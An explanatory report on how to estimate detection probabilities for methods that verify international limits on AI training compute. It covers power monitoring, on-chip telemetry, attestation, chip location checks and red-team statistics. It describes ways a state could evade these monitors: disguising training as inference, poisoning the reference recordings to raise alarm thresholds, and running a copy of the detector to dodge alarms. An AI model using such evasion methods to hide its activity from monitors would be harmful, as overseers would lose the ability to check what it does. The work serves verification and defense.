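# Estimating detection probabilities for untested AI verification technologies

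## What is a detection probability, and why does each layer need one?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as whatever raises one party's confidence that another is complying with an agreement, usually by catching violations. No verification scheme catches every violation, so judging a scheme requires estimating its detection probability, which is the chance that it will catch a given violation.

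For AI the matter is still hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made by AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As reported, neither agreement caps the computing power that either country may put into AI, but researchers are working on how the two could check such a cap (for example, Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

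Suppose the two countries agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP without declaring it. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of this limit. Each country is an inspected state, which may cheat, and each sends inspectors to the other or relies on an international body to do so. A cheater could disguise a forbidden run as permitted work, conduct it secretly in a known data centre, or build a secret data centre.

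### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for catching such a cheater. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm four claims: that declared work happened as declared, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large hidden data centres exist. A verification layer is a family of similar methods that could confirm all four claims on its own, and Baker and colleagues count six such layers.

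One layer is built into the AI chips. Security features could restrict a chip to approved system software and make it produce signed statements, called attestations, of the code and data it ran. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but inspectors would have to trust chips whose designers and manufacturers may answer to the inspected state.

Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use (power monitoring), and trusted computers check whether the declared work accounts for the total. The sensor layer also includes re-running random segments of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Inspectors could fit both kinds of device to existing chips, though the strongest taps would need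 redesigned hardware. A small undeclared run could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hope is that a large training run involves too many people to stay secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These layers need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. A state could confine the work to a small group that it vets and watches, and AI may take over much of the engineering.

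Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", but warn that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research is much further along. If the layers are independent, their detection probabilities are easy to combine into one figure, but because so many of the technologies are untested, nobody has those probabilities yet, a few early trials aside.

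### What the figure has to specify

A layer's detection probability is the chance that it reveals a specified violation, by a specified adversary, within a specified time, when inspectors have set a specified alarm threshold. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which they treat a reading as a sign of cheating. In symbols:

p = P(alarm | violation, adversary, time, threshold)

where the bar means "given". Change any of the four conditions and p changes, often by a lot.

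A detection probability should be conditional on a violation being under way. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper on cryptographic protocols by Aumann and Lindell, shows why with the example of a party that plays honestly 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%. No protocol could catch this party more than 1% of the time, because the rest of the time there is no cheating to catch. A protocol can therefore sensibly promise to catch half of all actual cheating, but not to catch the adversary half the time.

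A detection probability also has to specify the violation's size, location and stage of construction, because the chance of finding a hidden data centre varies with all three. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, takes 10,000 H100-equivalents as a scale at which it is possible to detect a facility (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). That number rests on a single analysis and does not establish how small a facility inspectors could find, and the survey lists too little work on active concealment among its limitations. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an underwater data centre would be much harder to detect once it was built. An underground one may be easier to find than an underwater one after completion, but its builders could disguise the construction as mining or civil works.

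*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a study of electricity meters, shows how much a detection probability can depend on the remaining conditions. Its basic test examines 300-second windows of power readings, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of windows at an innocent facility. When the operator varied the work as a form of concealment, the test flagged almost every window of some training runs but only 8 to 20% of the windows of others.

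An 8% chance of detection per window is low, but a day contains 288 windows. The run would set off about 23 alarms a day, compared with about three at an innocent facility, so inspectors who keep watching can tell the two apart. They can't treat a single alarm as proof, because an innocent facility has a 94% chance of at least one alarm in a day if the windows are independent. The study therefore evaluates whole sequences of windows. One of its rules flags a run only when the number of flagged windows would be improbable for an innocent facility, and after a day that rule had raised two false alarms in 2,000 innocent runs. The same meter monitoring the same run can therefore have a detection probability of 8% or close to 100%, depending on how long inspectors watch and what they count as an alarm. A claim that "power monitoring catches 90% of hidden training" can't be judged true or false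 until those conditions are specified.

Wasil and colleagues ask that warnings be early as well as reliable, meaning that they come before the cheater has gained a meaningful advantage. For a three-month training run, the probability of detection within a year is mostly the wrong measure, because detection could come after the run has finished.

### Chance and ignorance

A single probability can combine two different kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in a known process. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, of which the inspected state has secretly altered 100, and inspectors open 300 chosen at random. The chance that they open at least one altered server is about 95%, which can be calculated from these numbers alone. Inspectors can raise it to 99.8% by opening 600.

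An inspector who opens an altered server may still not notice the alteration. It may be too subtle for the inspectors' instruments, in which case they will miss it every time. Suppose the inspectors think their instruments are equally likely to work or not. The overall detection probability is then about 48% if they inspect 300 servers and about 50% if they inspect 600. Doubling the sample adds so little because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the instruments work, and only research into the instruments would reduce it.

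Detection by some proposed methods depends heavily on chance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that the inspected state first commit itself cryptographically to a record of everything its models produced, after which inspectors check a random part of the record. The part of the detection probability that comes from sampling can be calculated reliably. But for a technology that nobody has tried against a hostile state, most of the uncertainty is about whether the state can get around it at all. A figure of 0.8 for chip attestation would probably mean that someone is 80% confident that the inspected state has no way around it, not that attestation catches four attempts in five. If the state does have a way around it, it will work on every attempt.

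### From single layers to a combined figure

Governments want to know how likely the whole arrangement is to catch a cheater. They cannot measure this directly, because that would take many violations of the same agreement. They have to estimate it from the individual layers, so each layer needs its own detection probability.

If the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the calculation is short. A layer with detection probability p misses with probability 1 − p. The cheater escapes only if every layer misses, and for independent events the probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one layer detects the violation is whatever is left:

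P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheater can evade one mechanism with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.05. The chance of evading both is 0.01, so two fairly weak mechanisms are strong when combined. They note that this requires the strengths and weaknesses of the two mechanisms to be independent.

The effect is even stronger with three layers. The last column of this table adds a 10% chance that a single event disables all three layers.

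| Detection probability of each layer | All three miss | At least one detects | At least one detects, with a 10% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.657 | 0.591 |

In what Wasil and colleagues call the "Swiss cheese" model, one verification method catches what another misses. The model is appealing because combining three mediocre layers seems to give a respectable chance of detection, and a nearly perfect one if the layers are good.

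The last column adds a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, which is a single event or weakness that disables several layers at once. The three good layers then work only in the other 90% of cases, so the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893, and the cheater's chance of escape rises from under 1% to nearly 11%. Adding layers barely helps if the same event would disable them too, since six layers at 0.8 still give just under 0.9. The chance of detection can't exceed 0.9 however good the layers are, so once they are good, the common cause matters far more than the quality of any one of them.

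A single cause could weaken several of the six layers at once. A state that gives the forbidden work to a few dozen loyal, closely watched people weakens whistleblowing and interviews, and probably human intelligence too. The technical layers can also depend on the human ones. Chips that block forbidden work are one proposed answer to hidden data centres, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters of chips, probably with non-technical methods and satellite images. If intelligence misses a factory, the on-chip layer won't cover any of the chips made there.

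Some dependence between layers helps the inspectors. To subvert the chips, a state needs people to find flaws, tamper with hardware or swap a design at the factory, and any of them might reveal the plan. Baker and colleagues argue that the human layers therefore make the technical ones less likely to fail. Treating the layers as "largely independent" could thus make the combined detection probability too high or too low, and analysts can only put bounds on it while nobody knows how strongly the layers depend on each other.

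The formula also assumes that inspectors act on an alarm from any one layer, which increases false alarms as well as detections. If three independent layers each have a 5% false alarm rate, an innocent state will trigger at least one alarm 14% of the time. Requiring at least two layers to agree reduces this to 0.7%, but it also lowers the combined detection probability. If each layer has a detection probability of 0.8, the combined probability falls from 0.992 to 0.896. If each has only 0.3, it falls by about two thirds, from 0.657 to 0.216.

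Multiplying probabilities across layers also assumes that the layers all guard the same route, but a cheater has several routes. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the detection probability for the whole agreement is roughly that of its worst-guarded route. If the layers catch 99% of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 40% of those in hidden ones, the overall figure is roughly 40%. Even that may be too high, since a state could also split a violation into small pieces across several routes.

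### How much detection is enough

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they leave the required level of certainty to politics. A simple model at least shows what the politicians would be deciding. Let G be what the cheater gains from an undetected violation and L what it loses when caught. With probability 1 − p it gains G, and with probability p it loses L. Cheating does not pay if

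pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L).

The threshold detection probability is one half when gain and loss are equal. It falls to 0.1 when the loss is nine times the gain and rises to 0.9 when the gain is nine times the loss.

By the same condition, a detection probability p can deter a state whose gain is at most p / (1 − p) times its loss. Three independent layers at 0.8 give a p of 0.992, which deters gains of up to 124 times the loss. The 10% common-cause failure lowers p to 0.893 and the limit to about eight times the loss. That small drop in p turns a scheme that would stop almost any state into one that a tempted state might well defy.

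Cryptographers call an opponent who reasons like this a covert adversary, one who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their field had long worked with semi-honest adversaries, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in the journal version of *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert type, which they thought described many commercial, political and diplomatic settings well. Cheating is still possible, but their protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor, which the designer can choose to suit the stakes.

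A modest ε can be enough to deter cheating. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) presents a protocol that catches cheating with probability 1/4, which by the condition above deters anyone whose loss would be more than three times the gain. Cryptographers can set ε when they design a protocol. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, a party sends ten scrambled copies of a computation and the other side opens nine of them at random, so a single corrupted copy escapes one time in ten and ε is 9/10. Arms inspectors can't set the detection probability of a whistleblower programme this way, because it doesn't come from a known random process.

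The model also assumes that a cheater who is caught forfeits the gain. Aumann and Lindell treat forfeiture as a separate, stronger guarantee, noting that bank robbery would be less risky if caught robbers could keep the money. If a caught cheater keeps the gain, the condition becomes pL > G, and when gain and loss are equal, no detection probability below 1 is high enough. A trained AI model is easy to copy and hard to take back, so an alarm that comes after the training run has finished may let the cheater keep the gain.

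L is also uncertain. In the original covert model, as *Calling Out Cheaters* points out, an honest party that detects cheating cannot convince a third party, such as a judge. The paper's remedy is a certificate that the honest party can publish. A government that learns of a hidden training run from a secret source has the same problem but no such certificate, and the penalty may be small if its allies are not persuaded. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify what response would follow detection, or what would make that response a deterrent.

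A state may also want the prize badly enough to cheat despite a high chance of being caught. If its leaders believed that one undeclared run would bring a gain a hundred times greater than any penalty, the threshold would be 0.990. Three independent layers, each with a 0.8 probability of detection, would just exceed that threshold, but they would fall well short if there were a one-in-ten chance of a common-cause failure.

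## Which AI verification layers have been tested, and how?

Researchers have published measurements for two of the six layers, physical sensors and on-chip mechanisms. The other four have designs and precedents but hardly any data.

### Power monitoring

Power monitoring has had the fullest test so far. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, a high-end GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test treated idling and inference (running a finished model to answer prompts) as permitted and training as forbidden.

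Most detectors of hidden training learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden work, so they may miss disguises that those examples don't include. Kimpson fitted a model to permitted work only. It scores each five-second window of current by how much 25 features of the window's rhythm and frequencies differ from those of the permitted recordings. The model, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings scored above it.

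Kimpson then disguised training in five ways. In two of these, the chip alternated training with inference (time-sharing) or ran both at once (co-location). In the other three, Kimpson jittered the timing of the training steps, padded the steps, or lowered the chip's power limit. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, although it had been given no examples of training beforehand. That figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method.

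A stricter test used a day of recordings that Kimpson had set aside. They contained 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes and hidden in inference by time-sharing. The monitor looked at a new window every second and raised an alarm once it had flagged three out of five in a row. It caught all 188 episodes, though that result is still compatible with a small miss rate. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, based on 141 episodes, because in the other 47 an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably left over from the previous one. The day included no co-located training, although a co-located run had come closest to being mistaken for permitted work.

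The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, of which 8.35 hours were idling and less than half an hour was inference. It raised no alarms during inference, but that recording is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

A large data centre may hold 100,000 chips. If the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. To get one a day, they would have to cut the rate by a factor of about 270,000, which would require a much stricter threshold and probably lower the detection probability. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629. Permitted windows scored up to 0.68 and forbidden ones started at about 0.66, so a threshold high enough to clear every permitted window would miss some hidden training. The overlap came only from the first window of each inference run, and inspectors might be able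 to make an exception for those windows.

They could also keep the same threshold and act only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips. Whether this would work depends on how often false alarms coincide, which a test on one chip can't measure. Many chips might raise false alarms together when, for example, a data centre switches them all to a new kind of permitted work.

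### When the reference recording is corrupt

The whole method depends on its reference, a set of recordings of permitted work. Inspectors make these recordings on the inspected state's own chips while that state controls what the chips are running, so Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong.

When Kimpson left idling out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle, an error any inspector would notice. But when idling was missing from the recordings that train the model and present in those that set the threshold, the idle windows scored as highly unusual and pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so to an inspector it would have looked like a working monitor in a state that was following the rules.

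A cheater could cause the same failure on purpose. The recordings used to set the threshold totaled 340 windows (about 28 minutes). Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to them raised the threshold enough to cut detection of the best-hidden co-located run from 100% to zero.

The natural safeguard is a positive control, in which inspectors run some training themselves and check that the monitor detects it. This would have exposed the monitor with the idling error, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not the deliberate corruption, because the monitor still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time. A useful control has to resemble the disguised work, so inspectors must still guess what the disguise might be.

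The near-perfect detection figures therefore hold only if the reference is uncorrupted. If inspectors estimate a 20% chance that it is corrupted, their detection probability for that co-located run is about 80%, however well the monitor did in the laboratory.

### Other power tests

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the same kind of probe, also on a single H200, but trained their detector on labelled examples. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and the detector sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three, to see how well it would catch a disguise it hadn't seen. It caught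 at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88% under diluted LoRA, which mixes inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model.

An extra rule that looks for the short dip in power during each update raised the last figure to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote that rule after seeing the disguise beat their detector, so 48 to 88% is the better guide to how the detector would perform against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

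Kimpson rebuilt this detector from the published data and tried it on the new recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all three co-located runs, but it also misclassified as training every window in which the chip was reading prompts. The version trained without disguises made few such mistakes but missed one of the three runs completely. Some of these errors may be due to differences in sampling rate and filtering between the two set-ups, or to imperfections in the rebuilt detector, which reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings. Even so, neither version worked well on all of the new recordings, although the chip model and type of probe were the same.

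Inspectors are more likely to get a power meter on a whole building than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which Kimpson co-wrote, tests detection with a whole-building meter, but all of its power traces are simulated. Of the eight ways of hiding training that it tries, only extreme variation in the work per training step defeats the detector, concealing up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still catches at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this variation increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. These results are encouraging for a cheap passive meter, but someone still needs to repeat the test at a real data centre.

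### Mechanisms on the chips

AI chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a detector on nine such readings, taken once a second during about 117 chip-hours of work on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% overall accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows without training, which would come to nearly 90 false flags per chip per day.

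Rahman and Tajdari ran the field's closest equivalent to a test against an adaptive adversary. In each of five rounds, they devised new evasions aimed at the weaknesses of their latest detector, then retrained the detector on them. In the last round, the evader could study the detector's internals. One tactic was to run a copy of the detector alongside the hidden training and switch to innocent work whenever the copy began to flag the training. The fifth-round tactics evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the detector caught between 43% and 87% of the others. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the detection rate was above 99% even for unfamiliar disguises. However, the fifth-round tactics were tried on only one chip at a time.

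Rahman and Tajdari played both sides, so the evasions were limited to what two people could devise. They also assumed that the readings were genuine. An inspected state that controls the software could report false ones, and Rahman and Tajdari say that a usable system would need tamper-resistant readings signed by the hardware, as well as a protected monitoring program.

Attestation is more developed commercially, with some chips on sale already producing these signed statements, but it has been tested less as a verification layer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of more than 100 specialists, reports that such features typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and don't yet suit large-scale work on the biggest models. The summary doesn't include a rate at which attestation catches violations.

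Location checks use the same signing ability. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. Their "high" rating for the method's effectiveness is a judgement, and they cite no trial in which anyone tried to defeat it. They list possible attacks, such as using faster private fibre to make a chip seem closer, or taking over one of the servers. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in storage.

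A reply proves little if a cheater has copied the chip's secret key to a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which affect the order in which its parts update a shared counter when they all try at once. Across 24 rented H200s, one run of the test identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

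That result concerns identity. Tee and Happel did not measure distance or test against an adversary, and they say their method needs repeated red-teaming. Timing could be a serious problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheater who ran it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. In that time, the signal could cover almost 3,000 extra kilometres of optical fibre in each direction, enough for the chip to have been moved to another country.

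### Network taps and re-execution

The most detailed recent work on network taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), is still a design. It describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors keep the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. The device also rewrites details such as packet timing, in which an operator could hide messages.

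Cankaya and colleagues had not built a demonstration model of their device when they published in April 2026, so there is no detection rate to report. They expect building one to take a small team of engineers a few months. The device is meant to keep the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the building unnoticed, not to stop the run itself. It relies on other monitoring to ensure that no cable or radio bypasses it.

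Hashes are useful only if inspectors can check the data behind them, which they would do by re-running the declared work. But the same model given the same prompt can produce slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order. An honest operator could therefore fail the check, and a cheater could exploit the margin inspectors allow for such differences. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype at the AViD workshop that addresses this problem for inference. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary includes no error rates for it and lists verifying training as a direction for future research.

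### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

No trial of these methods against a hidden AI project seems to have been published. The available evidence is precedent from other fields. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects much of it, catalogues 28 possible mechanisms and ranks them by informal judgement.

The precedents show that governments will accept such measures, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the measures work. America's securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, so rewards bring in reports, but nobody can count the frauds that went unreported. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site, though no member has ever demanded one. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although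 scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

At least one real chip-smuggling case provides evidence about inspections of AI hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment which alleges that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. They recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. A single alleged deception isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but future red teams could try the same method.

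The table lists the best available test of each method. Only one tester kept devising new evasions as the detector improved, and that tester had also built the detector.

| Layer | Best test | Tester | Free to invent new evasions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring, single chip | One H200, 23.4 hours; caught 188 of 188 time-sharing episodes | Kimpson | No; five disguises that did not adapt to the detector |
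| Power monitoring, whole facility | Simulated data only; caught at least 87% of the best-hidden runs over a day | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Only in simulation; eight strategies of the testers' own |
| On-chip readings | Nine GPU models; caught 43–87% of the hardest unfamiliar evasions | Rahman and Tajdari | Yes, for five rounds, against their own detector |
| Attestation | No published detection rate | None | – |
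| Chip location | Identified 24 H200s with 98.8–100% accuracy; distance not tested | Tee and Happel | No adversary |
| Network taps | Design only | None | – |
| Re-execution | Prototype for inference; no published error rate | Rinberg | No adversarial test reported |
| Inspections | No trial; one alleged deception | None | – |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence | No published trial for AI | None | – |

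## How much can a few red-team trials show?

Kimpson's power monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes. Its detection probability could still be below 100%, and it isn't obvious what estimate to use. The same problem will arise whenever a red team (people asked to play the cheater) tries to get past a verification layer a few dozen times and fails every time.

### A run of successes

Suppose that a layer catches the red team in all n of n trials, and that the trials are independent and share the same detection probability p. The chance of this result is pⁿ. If p were 0.5, ten detections in ten trials would happen about 0.1% of the time, so that result more or less rules out a p of 0.5. It doesn't rule out a p of 0.8, which would produce the same result 11% of the time.

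By convention, statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The lowest p still compatible with n successes is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p_low = 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. Over many such tests, a bound calculated this way exceeds the true detection probability at most one time in twenty.

The last column of the table gives the largest gain from cheating that each bound would deter. As before, this is p / (1 − p) times the loss.

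| Trials, all successful | Lower bound on detection probability | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 86% | 6.2 |
| 59 | 95% | 19 |
| 299 | 99% | 99 |

When n is more than about 20, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a miss, the chance of a miss could still be as high as 3/n, so cutting that figure by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. Running that many trials is practical for a current probe on one chip, but hardly practical for a search for hidden data centres, where each trial would need a decoy building.

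If the red team gets through once in ten trials, the lower bound falls from 74% to 61%. Under the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, the bound is the detection probability p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. For nine detections in ten trials, that means solving p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p) = 0.05. To reach a bound of 95%, testers need 93 trials with one miss and 124 with two. The same method gives a two-sided interval when the chance is set to 2.5% at each end.

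Testers can repair the layer after a miss and test it again, as long as they restart the count from zero. The earlier successes came from a different version of the layer, so adding them to the new total would overstate the evidence.

### Adding a prior

A confidence bound uses only the trials. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what she believed about p beforehand, and updates it. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a / (a + b). The likelihood of k detections and m misses is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^m, which has the same form, so updating only requires addition. Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + m), with a mean of

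(a + k) / (a + b + k + m).

In effect, a and b are the numbers of detections and misses that the analyst assumes for the layer before any trial. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally likely. The next table compares it with a sceptical and an optimistic prior when every trial succeeds.

| Prior | Mean before any trial | After 3 of 3 | After 10 of 10 | After 100 of 100 |
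|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Optimistic, Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The sceptic's and the optimist's estimates are still far apart after three trials but nearly agree after a hundred. A single figure published after three trials would therefore mostly reflect the prior of whoever calculated it. Most verification layers will have had closer to three serious trials than a hundred, so an analyst should give the estimate under several priors and explain where each prior came from.

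The choice between Bayesian and classical methods matters much less. With a uniform prior, ten successes leave a 5% chance that p is below 76%, and the classical bound is almost the same, at 74%.

### What counts as one trial

Applied to Kimpson's 188 episodes, the formula gives a lower bound of 98.4%. But it assumes that the episodes were independent, and all 188 used the same disguise (time-sharing) on the same chip and came from seven recording runs on a single day. If something about that chip or disguise made detection easy, it would have done so in every episode.

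Counting runs instead of episodes leaves seven successes and a bound of 65%. Counting disguises leaves one success and a bound of 5%, which is almost no information. Kimpson's separate test on five-second windows provides more evidence about disguises, since the model caught all five. That test drew on about 2,200 windows of disguised training, but it sampled only five of the disguises a cheater might use, so the bound is 55%.

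Even 55% is generous, because it holds only if the five disguises were drawn at random from all those a cheater might use. Kimpson chose them, and acknowledges that they don't include diluted LoRA, the disguise that had weakened earlier detectors most. A real cheater would look for whichever disguise works best instead of picking one at random.

The truth usually lies between counting every episode and counting only the groups. If the trials come in groups of about m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then n trials are worth roughly

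n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kimpson's runs had about 27 episodes each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 188 episodes are worth about 52 independent trials and the bound is 94%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth between 13 and 14, and the bound is 80%.

Analysts normally estimate ρ from the way misses bunch together, which is impossible when there are no misses. Kimpson's method for calculating bounds includes a correction for bunching. It repeatedly resamples the results in blocks of four consecutive episodes and uses the resampled bound if that is lower than the exact one. But when the record is perfect, every resample is also perfect, so the correction has no effect. Analysts then have to set ρ by judging how much the trials had in common.

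Testers with a fixed budget should therefore vary their trials before they repeat them. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about other disguises from another 188 episodes of time-sharing. Detecting a sixth disguise in a single trial would raise the bound across disguises from 55% to 61%, and inspectors would learn even more from a failure to detect it.

### A rehearsal for dismantling warheads

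The United States ran a large trial of this kind in 1967. It had offered to take 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium out of military use if the Soviet Union gave up 40,000 kg, with both sides destroying warheads to supply the material. Each side would need to know that the other's warheads were real. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the trial, called Field Test 34 or FT-34, was the culmination of a joint programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up in 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible.

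*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report on the test, describes how 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers, followed weapons through four American plants over four months. They examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, and had to call each one real unless they had a reason to think otherwise. Some teams could only weigh the weapons and measure their exteriors. Others could also look through access doors and use Geiger counters. Some of these teams also had instruments that identify nuclear materials, and some of those could study X-rays as well.

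| Access | Fakes called fake | Rate the designers expected | Real weapons called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior only | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| Open doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Neutron and gamma instruments | 53% | 50% | 8% |
| X-rays | 62% | 75% | 5% |

With the lowest access, inspectors were five times as likely to call a real weapon fake as to catch an actual fake, so their accusations were misleading. The agency attributed many of the calls at this level to guessing. Team size mattered much less than what the inspectors could see.

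The 62% detection rate with X-rays depended on the mix of fakes, so it should not be read as a general detection probability for inspectors with X-rays. There were only four designs of fake. The designers meant three of them to fail, one at each of the three higher levels of access, and the fourth, a modified warhead section from a Hawk missile, to pass at all three. If all 32 fakes had been Hawks, the rate would presumably have been much lower. However many calls the teams made, they were judging only four designs, which were not a random sample of what the Soviet Union might have built.

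Inspectors also had to check the uranium and plutonium removed from the weapons, using laboratories run by the host. Laboratory staff tampered with 187 of the 504 operations on samples. In one trick, they replaced part of the measuring instrument with a part that already held a different sample, then switched to that sample by remote control after the inspectors had loaded their own. Inspectors caught seven of the 187, or 4%. If these were independent trials, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 1.5% to 7.6%.

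The trials were clearly not independent. One team made three of the seven catches because of a single malfunction in a doctored instrument. Another catch came when a technician remarked, in front of the inspectors, that someone had changed a part the night before. After the hosts fixed the instrument and briefed the technicians, those tricks worked. At the end, three professional scientists from the company that ran one of the plants repeated the analyses and caught none of 12 attempts. By the same arithmetic as before, none in 12 is compatible with a detection probability as high as 22%, so this result doesn't prove that experts had no chance of catching the cheating.

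The agency called even 4% a substantial risk for the cheater, which makes sense if the cheating has to continue. At that rate, someone who tampers with 50 samples has an 85% chance of being caught at least once, if the chance of detection is independent for each sample. In FT-34, most of the catches came from faults that the hosts could correct, so a practised cheater would have faced a risk lower than the average detection rate.

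Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted the value of a field test, according to the commission's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967). But the test exposed problems that years of routine work at the same plants had not. Inspectors tried to confirm that the weight of material leaving the plants matched the weight of weapons going in. Poor scales, inconsistent records and arithmetic errors left gaps of up to 800 pounds in a batch, which is about 3% of the batch's weight but about 93% of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from it. A plant disposing of old weapons could tolerate such an error, but an inspector relying on the weights could have missed the loss of nearly all the nuclear material in a batch.

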